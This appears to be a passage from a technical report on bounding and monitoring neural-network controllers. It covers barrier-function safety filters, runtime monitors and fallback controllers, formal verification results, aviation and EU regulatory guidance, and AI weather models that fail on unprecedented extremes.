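The drone's cells are an example of a barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is zero or more where the state is safe and negative where it is not. A safety filter based on it requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − β) · h(current state), with β between 0 and 1.

The safety margin may therefore shrink by at most a fraction β per step and can never become negative. The filter needs a suitable h, a measurement of the state and a model that predicts the next state.

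Suppose h is a drone's distance from a wall in metres, u₁ is its speed toward the wall, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The next distance is h − 0.1u₁. With β = 0.1, the condition becomes u₁ ≤ h, so the drone may approach at 2 m/s from 2 metres away but only at 0.5 m/s from half a metre. If the network proposes the velocity p, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every step:

minimize (u₁ − p₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)², subject to u₁ ≤ h.

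Half a metre from the wall, the filter changes a proposed command of (3, 1) to (0.5, 1), which slows the approach and leaves the motion along the wall unchanged. Each additional obstacle adds a condition, and the computer searches for the command closest to the proposed one that meets them all.

If the filter's model is wrong, the guarantee fails. Suppose a wind that the model leaves out pushes the drone toward the wall at 0.7 m/s. If the network keeps outputting speeds above the filter's limit, the distance to the wall changes from h to 0.9h − 0.07 at each step. From 2 metres away, the drone hits the wall after about 1.3 seconds, even though every command it received was within the limit.

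Engineers can allow for an unknown wind of up to D by requiring u₁ ≤ h − D. With D = 0.7, the drone would be safe in this wind. With D = 2, it would also be safe in stronger winds, but in this wind it could get no closer than 1.3 metres to the wall, which might make it useless indoors.

There may also be no permitted command. In the unstable system from the control examples, x′ = 1.2x + u with u between −1 and 1, recovery is impossible above 5. Suppose a filter with β = 0.5 uses h = 8 − x because damage starts at 8. At x = 7, the command u = −1 is still permitted and leads to 7.4. From there, even the strongest correction leads to 7.88, and the margin falls from 0.6 to 0.12, more than the condition allows, so no command is permitted at 7.4. Recovery had already become impossible when the state passed 5. With h = 5 − x, there would always have been a permitted command on that side. Choosing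 the barrier therefore requires knowing where recovery is still possible, which is hard to calculate for a complicated system.

### Estimating the model's error in flight

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts its own safety margin. While a drone flies, a small neural network learns the difference between the motion predicted by a standard model and the motion the sensors record. Conformal prediction then estimates how large the remaining error may be. It takes recent errors, gives the newest more weight, and finds a value D that covers, say, 90% of them. The filter selects the command closest to the original one that would be safe for every error up to D. As the network learns, D shrinks and the drone can fly closer to obstacles.

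The researchers tested this on a 38-gram quadrotor. It followed a figure-eight path past two obstacles while fans blew at 7.6 m/s, and it had to stay at least one metre from the centre of each obstacle. The figures are averages over five flights.

| Controller | Share of time too close | Average distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin, no learned correction | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
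| Earlier adaptive method, two versions | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning starts after about 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning starts after about 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained on one flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained on two flights | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The new method was far safer than the earlier adaptive one, but the simple worst-case margin was safer still. Neural Barriers allowed flight closer to the obstacles than that margin did, but with more violations.

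The guarantee is only probabilistic, so the violations are compatible with it. With a 90% confidence level and 100 commands per second, a 150-second flight could include 1,500 commands with an error larger than D. Most would do no harm, because the drone is usually not at the boundary. But the 90% figure also assumes that future errors resemble recent ones, and a sudden gust can make that assumption false. Weighting recent errors more heavily helps only after some of the new errors have occurred.

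The version in the flight tests also estimates the true error from noisy measurements of the drone's motion. Pan and colleagues derive a stricter margin that avoids this approximation, but they assume known limits on how fast the motion and the model's error can change. In a simulation with a changing disturbance, the robot stayed an average of 2.62 metres from the obstacle with the stricter margin, 1.59 metres with the simple worst-case margin, and 0.36 metres with the approximate version.

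### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Filters correct unsafe commands, but they need a description of which commands are safe, and nobody has a usable one for tasks such as folding clothes. A runtime monitor can instead check for signs that the network can't handle its current input, and trigger a fallback.

Some monitors score the input, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training example or how much several networks trained for the same task disagree on it. Others watch the output. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which raises an alarm when a robot's planned actions are inconsistent from moment to moment. This catches erratic behaviour, but it can miss a policy that keeps returning the same output while the robot stalls or drifts off, because that output is consistent. Sentinel treats such failures as a separate category. A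 network whose output has settled at a constant on unfamiliar inputs, as in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, could fail this way.

Most scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to say what value is dangerous. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, instead calculate how wrong a prediction could be, in the same units as the prediction. The simplest version assumes that neither the true function nor the network changes faster than a known rate L. If they differ by at most ε at the nearest training input, then at a distance d from it

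error ≤ 2Ld + ε.

Each of the two functions can move by at most Ld, and in the worst case they move in opposite directions, so the error can grow by up to 2Ld. The hypothetical brightness unit from the start of the report was trained on images up to a brightness of 120. If L = 0.1 volts per step and ε = 0, its error could reach 2 volts at a brightness of 130, 27 volts at 255 and about 13,000 volts at 65,535. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 2 volts would set the monitor to trip above 130.

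Unlike the limits above, this bound concerns whether an output is right. However, it requires knowing L for the true function, and the data can't establish how fast that function changes where there are no data. Ataei and colleagues used a network design that allows a tighter bound, and tested what happens if L is too small. On a noisy cosine, 1.5% of test values fell outside the bound with the full estimate of L, compared with 44.5% with a tenth of that estimate. The predictions were about equally accurate in both cases, so checking the network's accuracy would not have revealed that L was too small.

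In another test, the researchers removed all training data from the middle of five curves and hid a bump there. Two established uncertainty methods for neural networks, SNGP and DUE, gave ranges that missed the true value at 54–98% of points in the gap. The new bound missed none, but its ranges were wide, averaging between 7 and 37 units around a bump 10 units high. A Gaussian process missed points on only one of the five curves and gave much narrower ranges. It probably benefited from the bump having the same Gaussian shape as its kernel.

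A barrier filter can set its margin D to such a bound. Ataei and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a car avoiding other cars with unknown behaviour. Their new bound reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more failures but also stops more runs that would have succeeded. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports results for a monitor that reads values inside a real robot's policy network. On a task with a stove, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm. A monitor that learns from examples of failure can also face unfamiliar inputs. This one missed all four attempts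 that failed on the first cup, because they stopped before reaching any state it had learned.

*ReAP* (2026) measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm. The stove monitor scores 80% and the cup monitor 72%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 50%. *ReAP* also scores how early the warning comes, since an alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped the cup.

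Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, but in a working system failures should be rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 failed, a monitor with the stove task's rates would catch about 7 of them and raise about 124 false alarms. Operators might well start to ignore it. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain, since one false alarm in 8 successful runs is consistent with a rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

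### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm helps only if something safer can take over. The Simplex architecture, first developed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, provides such a backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller may only need to land a drone or stop a car, which makes it easier to verify. NASA's conventional flight controls played a similar role on the F-15. The backup must also not share the fault that triggered the switch. On Ariane 5, the backup measuring unit had the same fault as the main one because both ran the same software.

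The switch must come while the safe controller can still recover. In the unstable system above, a safe controller can prevent further growth from any state up to 5. If the learned controller returns the worst possible command, u = 1, for one more step before the switch takes effect, the state goes from x to 1.2x + 1, which stays within 5 only if x is at most 3.33. This limit falls to 1.94 if the switch takes two steps and to 0.79 if it takes three. A slow monitor therefore either acts too late, as the 6 g limit on the F-15 did, or confines the learned controller to a small range.

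*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that make this kind of calculation during operation. They compute which states the system could reach next and switch before it can leave the safe region. The monitors again need a model of the system, and they must finish the calculation in time to switch.

The boundary between states a walking robot can recover from and states it can't is too complicated to derive by hand. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict whether a fallback balancing policy could bring a humanoid to a stable stand within three seconds. The monitor hands control to the fallback policy if the predicted chance of recovery is poor or if the state is too unfamiliar for a reliable prediction.

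If the training data were narrow, a monitor that treated every unfamiliar state as dangerous would stop the robot too often. Feng and colleagues therefore train a second policy to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states that it might still recover from, and record what happens when the fallback takes over. They report that this made the monitor more accurate and helped it cover more of the states the robot can recover from. The monitor also worked on a real humanoid without further training.

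Engineers can allow more time for the switch by also clipping the learned controller's command. If they clip it to ±0.4 but let the safe controller use the full range, the state after one more bad step is at most 1.2x + 0.4. The monitor can then start the switch as late as x = 3.83 if the switch takes one step, or x = 2.86 if it takes two.

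## How can a bound be shown to hold before deployment?

Before deployment, engineers can use verification to work out how large a network's outputs can get. Verification takes a stated range of inputs and computes a range that must contain every output the network can return for them. Testing cannot prove such a limit, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried.

### Interval propagation

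The simplest method, interval propagation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It is easy to follow on the two-unit network worked by hand earlier:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

For inputs from 0 to 4, the steps are:

- x − 1 lies between −1 and 3, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 3, and twice that lies between 0 and 6.
- x − 3 lies between −3 and 1, so ReLU(x − 3) lies between 0 and 1.
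- The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 6 − 0 = 6.

The true outputs run from 0 to 5, so the certified range is correct but too wide. An output of 6 would require ReLU(x − 1) to be 3, which happens only at x = 4, and ReLU(x − 3) to be 0, which happens only up to x = 3. Interval propagation includes this impossible combination because it does not account for both units receiving the same x. In a deep network, each layer also starts from the loose ranges of the layer before it. If each of 20 layers made the range twice as wide as necessary, the final range would be about a million times too wide.

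For inputs from 0 to 1000, the same steps certify outputs from −997 to 1998, while the true outputs run from 0 to 1001. The certificate for inputs from 0 to 4 was valid, but it does not cover x = 1000, where the output is far above the certified limit of 6. If engineers also clip the input to between 0 and 4, the output cannot exceed 6, whatever the sensor reading.

### Linear relaxation and case splitting

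Linear relaxation gives tighter ranges by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between 0 and 4, ReLU(x − 1) never rises above the line 0.75x, and ReLU(x − 3) never falls below the line x − 3. Substituting these lines gives

f(x) ≤ 2 · 0.75x − (x − 3) = 0.5x + 3.

At x = 4 this is 5, the true maximum. The lower limit needs a line below ReLU(x − 1) and one above ReLU(x − 3). Any line s(x − 1) with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(x − 1), and 0.25x stays above ReLU(x − 3). The best choice is s = 0.125, which gives

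f(x) ≥ 2 · 0.125(x − 1) − 0.25x = −0.25.

Splitting the range of x into two cases removes the remaining gap. If x is at most 1, both units are off and the output is 0. If x is between 1 and 4, ReLU(x − 1) is exactly x − 1, and ReLU(x − 3) is at most (x − 1)/3. The output is then at least 2(x − 1) − (x − 1)/3, which is never negative.

| Method | Outputs for inputs 0 to 4 | Outputs for inputs 0 to 1000 |
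|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1 to 6 | −997 to 1998 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slopes | −0.25 to 5 | −0.997 to 1001 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1001 |
| True range | 0 to 5 | 0 to 1001 |

Splitting every unit into on and off cases can take far too long in a larger network, because 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools therefore split only where the straight-line bounds are too loose to prove the desired limit, and they drop each case as soon as they have proved the limit for it.

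### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test of these methods is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as turning left. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

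Researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One of them limits the size of an output by requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 tasks.

The first attempts at verification took between seconds and days per task, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verification has since become much faster. The competition allowed 116 seconds per task, and three tools solved all 186 tasks. They proved the property in 139 and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in the other 47. A deliberately simple tool that used linear relaxation without splitting proved only 54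 of the 139.

### How large a network can be

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight the year before. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition. The table shows some of its results and counts both proofs and counterexamples as solutions.

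| Networks | Adjustable weights | Inputs covered by each task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with a safety certificate | 1,000–4,000 | Every state in a bounded region | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Stated ranges of positions, headings and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000–37 million | Stated ranges of inputs | 194 of 194 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | Electricity demand close to a known case | 68 of 69 |
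| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to each pixel value of one image | 123 of 200 |

Some of these tasks directly concern the size of an output. For the database software, the tools had to prove that the network's answer stays within a stated interval. In the power-grid tasks, the tools checked whether a network's plan could exceed the limits on generators, voltages or transmission lines by more than a set tolerance.

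The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers were more than a thousand times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of their tasks. One reason is that transformers contain operations that are harder than ReLU to enclose between straight lines. Another is that the people who chose the transformer tasks had removed those that a simple method could solve. They had also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, so these results do not show how well the tools handle the normalized designs described earlier.

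The range of inputs a proof covers matters at least as much as the size of the network. A proof for VGG16 covers only images that closely resemble one photograph, so it would not apply if the camera began producing much brighter images. The proofs for the small controllers cover far more of what the system could encounter, but those controllers have only two to six inputs.

### Errors in the tools

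Verification tools can make errors, so a reported proof may be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one case for α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, far more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the tasks were unlikely to expose false ones because their designers had removed most of those with known counterexamples. ACT had 10 recorded errors on other tasks.

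Vibecheck, the tool in second place, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The competition's organizers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would not have to trust the tool.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results, and different computers can round differently. A network with a proven limit of 12 volts might therefore return very slightly more. Engineers can allow for this by proving a limit somewhat below the physical one.

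### Following a closed loop over time

Reachability analysis extends verification to a whole control loop. It starts from a range of possible states and computes every command the network could give, then every state that could follow. It repeats this for each time step. If none of the computed ranges contains a dangerous state, the system is safe for the period covered, provided the model of the physical system is accurate.

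The ranges can become much too wide because the excess width from each step carries over into the next. For example, take the earlier controller that recovered from x = 3 but failed from x = 4. In its training range, from −1 to 1, the command u = −0.4x halves the deviation at every step of the system x′ = 0.9x + u, so a deviation that starts in this range is at most 0.0625 after four steps.

Interval propagation gives a very different answer. In the first step, 0.9x lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and u lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The method adds these ranges to get −1.3 to 1.3, ignoring that u always pushes against x. The result includes states outside the training range, where the controller's commands are much stronger, so the computed limits on the deviation then grow to 2.32, 5.79 and 17.6. No starting point between −1 and 1 leads to a runaway, although these limits suggest one.

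Better tools track the relationship between the state and the command, and in this example they would find the exact range. But in most real systems the set of possible states has a complicated shape, and a tool has to enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger one. Suppose the larger shape adds 0.1 to the computed limit at each step. The total excess stays below 0.2 if the system halves every deviation at each step, but reaches about 19 after 20 steps if the system multiplies every deviation by 1.2.

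Engineers don't need to follow the system step by step if they can find a range of states that it never leaves. The same controller takes every state between −3 and 3 to a state between −2.7 and 2.7. This check proves that a system that starts between −3 and 3 will always stay in that range, and that the controller's command will never exceed 5.4 in size. The check fails for the range from −4 to 4, because x = 4 leads to −4.3.

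The competition included tasks of this kind. For the small controllers in the table, the tools had to show that the system would stay within a safe region, and three tools solved all 12 tasks. In another set, two tools solved all 80 tasks about the stability of a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The task designers had replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof covers only the approximation. An engineer would still have to show that the real aircraft behaves similarly enough.

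### From operating conditions to input ranges

Verification requires a numerical range of inputs, but engineers usually describe a system's intended use in words. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to operate. For a delivery robot, these might be dry pavements, daylight and speeds below 6 km/h.

Some of these conditions translate easily into input limits, such as a speed limit of 6 km/h, which gives an upper limit for one input. "Daylight" does not give useful limits for the pixels of a camera image, because any pixel can be bright or dark in daylight. The only safe range for each pixel is the camera's full scale, which also allows images of pure noise.

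One set of competition tasks involves a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. The designers placed an image-generating network in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine verification tools solved all 60 tasks. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real runway may look different in snow or at night.

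### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it wants evidence an AI system performs safely "within its declared operational domain" (EASA, 2026). This evidence includes robustness tests and monitoring during operation. The agency also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases.

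EASA gives more detailed guidance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers both the operational domain of the whole system and the ODD of its learned part. Applicants should provide monitors that check whether inputs are inside the ODD and whether outputs are within stated performance limits. The guidance therefore includes all three safeguards (an ODD, detection of inputs outside it, and checks on outputs), but it is not binding. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that the guidance gives developers only limited help with defining the ODD and tracing it through to the network.

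A proposed third issue would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations without a human present. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August 2026. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step in the agency's rulemaking. The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026.

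The aviation industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the planned publication date, but in December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The draft uses an ODD for each learned component, but its requirements for monitoring and output limits are not final. Reinforcement learning will need further work, and the committee plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in mid-2027. Like other industry standards, ED-324 will not be binding by itself, but regulators can accept it as a way to meet their rules.

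### Cars and functional safety

In the car industry, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur even though no part has failed, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. Under this standard, manufacturers should look for conditions within the operational design domain (ODD) that could trigger such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies similar ideas to AI in road vehicles. Developers should define the range of inputs that the AI system must handle, and the possible safety measures include detecting unfamiliar inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on outputs, because a safe limit depends on the vehicle and the function.

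ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions more broadly, including in industrial equipment. It comes closest to the methods in the previous section, because it describes supervisors that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to a fallback controller. However, it is a technical report, so it explains options and contains no requirements. All three documents are voluntary for manufacturers unless a contract or regulation requires them.

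### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its wording is much more general. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. An explanatory passage gives the example of a system that stops safely when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. The article does not require an ODD by name, a detector for unfamiliar inputs or a limit on outputs.

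Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This requirement does not cover another kind of feedback loop, in which a fixed controller's own actions lead it into unfamiliar states.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to delay them, partly because the technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements were late. According to the law firm Garrigues, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

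Different rules will apply to some of the systems most relevant to extreme commands. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moves machinery to a sectoral approach, to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The detailed requirements for an industrial robot arm would therefore come mainly from machinery law. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, an AI system has no safety function if it serves only automation or convenience, so the definition may exclude some networks that move machines.

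## When is a bounded prediction still dangerous?

A robot arm can still hit someone at 5 volts even if its network can never output more than 12 volts. A limit can also rule out the correct output. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from weather and climate models, because the correct prediction is occasionally more extreme than anything in their training data.

### A tree-based scheme in a warmer climate

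In an early example, *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (O'Gorman and Dwyer, 2018) trained a random forest to imitate a conventional formula for convection, then ran it inside a simplified global climate model. A forest can't predict values outside the range of its training examples. None of those examples had negative rainfall, so the forest never predicted any, and the limit also helped the simulations run stably. In the climate it had learned from, the forest reproduced average and extreme rainfall.

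The researchers then used the same forest in a climate 6.5°C warmer. Within about 25 degrees of the equator, it had no skill at predicting how convection heats the air. The simulated changes in tropical rainfall were wrong and much too large, even though every output stayed within the forest's limits. The training data contained no air columns as hot as those in the warmer tropics, and none where the weather-producing layer of the atmosphere reached as high.

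Training on both climates solved the problem. So did training on the warm climate alone, because its higher latitudes resemble the tropics of the cooler climate. Training on the cooler climate alone did not work, because nothing in it resembles the warm tropics. Later studies found related failures in much larger neural networks that forecast the weather, and some propose the same remedy of adding simulated extremes to the training data.

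### Cyclones missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and then takes its own prediction as the next input. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3–5 cyclones, along with a quarter of the data.

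They trained further versions on four other datasets, using five sets of random starting weights for each. The test storms were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

| What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Followed the strengthening fairly well, but were somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
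| Strong cyclones everywhere | Barely went below 980 hPa, and predicted weakening if the storm was already strong at the start |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | In that region, all storms strengthened, and forecasts for 3 of 13 were about as good as with the full data |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | In that region, all storms strengthened, but less accurately than with the full data |

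In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. In almost all of the 255 forecasts from the model version trained on the full data, the storm's central pressure fell below 970 hPa, but about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have seen a plausible Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem either, because this version did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths.

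The reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics driven by different physical processes. The network could therefore return such values, but did not do so for a tropical cyclone. A range check based on all the training data would have passed both the correct forecast and the wrong one.

The last two rows of the table are the exception. A version trained on strong cyclones in one ocean could forecast them to some extent in another. A network may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data contain a physically similar event from elsewhere. The study tested only one model, which the researchers chose partly because newer ones cost much more to train.

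### Tests of newer weather models

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested several newer AI models on events that broke the records in their training data. Most of these models were more accurate on average than HRES, a leading physics-based model, but HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI forecasts of record heat were generally too cool, and the error grew almost linearly with how far the temperature exceeded the old record. This would happen if the forecasts stopped rising near the old record, and the researchers compare it to an "implicit (soft) cap".

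Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that much of this gap comes from how the models were compared. The AI models in the earlier study return a single forecast, and training with squared error pushes that forecast toward the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37 or 41. The best forecast by squared error is 39, which is below the record even though the chance of a new record is 50%. A forecast that is too low therefore doesn't prove that the model can't extrapolate.

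Wessel and colleagues tested two AI models that return many possible forecasts, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against a physics-based set of 50 forecasts. Of the heat records in 2022, 39–45% were hotter than every physics-based forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. By comparison, 9–17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 forecast, and 11–21% were hotter than every WeatherGen forecast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so most of the gap between the physics-based set and the AI models came from physics-based forecasts that were too cool or too close together. The AI models still did better on the main scores for records, although the results were mixed with a different reference dataset.

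Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Their test is also easier than one in which all strong cyclones are removed from the training data, because a record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid.

Cyclone winds remain a weak point. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested the same two AI models on cyclones from 2025. WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, predicted storm locations better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared. Yet both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, especially early in the forecast. The main training dataset itself understates cyclone winds, and the AI models' wind speeds stayed close to it even after further training on better data. Nobody had removed strong cyclones from the training data, so a lack of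 them can't be the whole explanation.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates possible continuations of a rainstorm in southeast Texas. The researchers withheld from training 96 stretches of rainfall with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the first hours of each one and told it to generate an extreme storm. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and its peak intensity, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms. StormGen could therefore produce storms of a kind it had never seen, but the researchers had told it that the storm would be extreme, which is what FourCastNet failed to predict.

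### Ordinary commands in the wrong place

An output can also be dangerous when neither it nor the correct value is extreme. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The restriction, dated 11 November, covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states.

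These reports mention no extreme steering, speed or braking. They also give no technical cause, so it is unclear whether unfamiliar inputs played a part.

The incidents show why limiting the size of a car's commands is not enough. Driving into a closed lane at 90 km/h can take exactly the same commands as driving along an open one. A safety filter could keep the car out of the closed lane, but only if it received the lane's location from a map, a sensor or the construction crew. If the filter relied on the same perception system as the driving software, it would miss any closure that system missed.

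### Faults that a limit hides

If clipping reduces a 6,550-volt command to 12 volts, the result looks like any other 12-volt command. A component that receives only the clipped value can't detect that the network has failed. Something similar happened on Qantas flight 72, where a false reading passed the range check after averaging.

In the cyclone experiment, a fault produced a plausible value without any clipping. A few forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5. But Sun and colleagues found that these simulations were becoming unstable and later blew up. Anyone who checked only the pressure at that moment would have mistaken these runs for the most accurate ones.

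If engineers log commands before clipping, as suggested earlier, they can use the number of clipped commands to trigger an alarm. Suppose a controller sends 100 commands per second, and in normal operation the limit clips one in 1,000, or about six per minute. The alarm could go off at the 20th clipped command in any minute. If clipped commands occurred independently, false alarms would occur about once in four months of continuous operation. If a fault pushed every command past the limit, the alarm would go off within 0.2 seconds.

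In practice, clipped commands are likely to come in bursts, for instance during a sharp but correct manoeuvre, so false alarms would be more common than this. NASA's F-15 limiter, which used a similar rule, had this problem mostly in the largest simulated failures.

The count also reveals nothing about errors inside the limits. FourCastNet's forecasts of a moderate storm would never have triggered it.

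Engineers need a different count for networks with a built-in limit, because these networks have no clipped outputs to count. A network that returns 12·tanh(z) gives 12.00 volts for both z = 5 and z = 500, so engineers would have to record z. If the network uses layer normalization, they could record the standard deviation the layer divides by, which keeps growing with the input after the output levels off.

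### When the default is the dangerous output

Some bounded models and many safeguards fall back on a default output such as zero, but that default is not always safe. A robot arm that holds a 5-kilogram load 60 centimetres from its joint needs a torque of about 29 newton-metres to keep still. If the torque drops to zero and no brake engages, the load falls nearly 30 centimetres in the first quarter of a second.

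The average of the training data can be equally bad. Suppose a car learns from drivers who avoid an obstacle straight ahead, half by steering 20 degrees left and half by steering 20 degrees right. The average is zero, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. This output is well within the training range, but no driver chose it in that situation.

Many networks' predictions drift toward the constant with the lowest average training loss as their inputs become less familiar. Kang and colleagues used this tendency by choosing training targets that make the constant correspond to a cautious action. Their system could assign an image to a class or abstain. Its network learned to predict the reward for each option, which was +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. The system chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

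With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The constant is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions have drifted all the way to it abstains. The network can also abstain after a partial drift. If the best class has a predicted reward of 0.9 on a familiar image, abstaining becomes the best option once that prediction has moved about a fifth of the way to −3.5.

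The same rewards also favor abstaining on familiar images unless one class is very likely to be correct. If a class is correct with probability p, choosing it gives an average reward of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 80%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.1, the constant for each class would be 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, slightly better than abstaining, and the network would guess on unfamiliar images.

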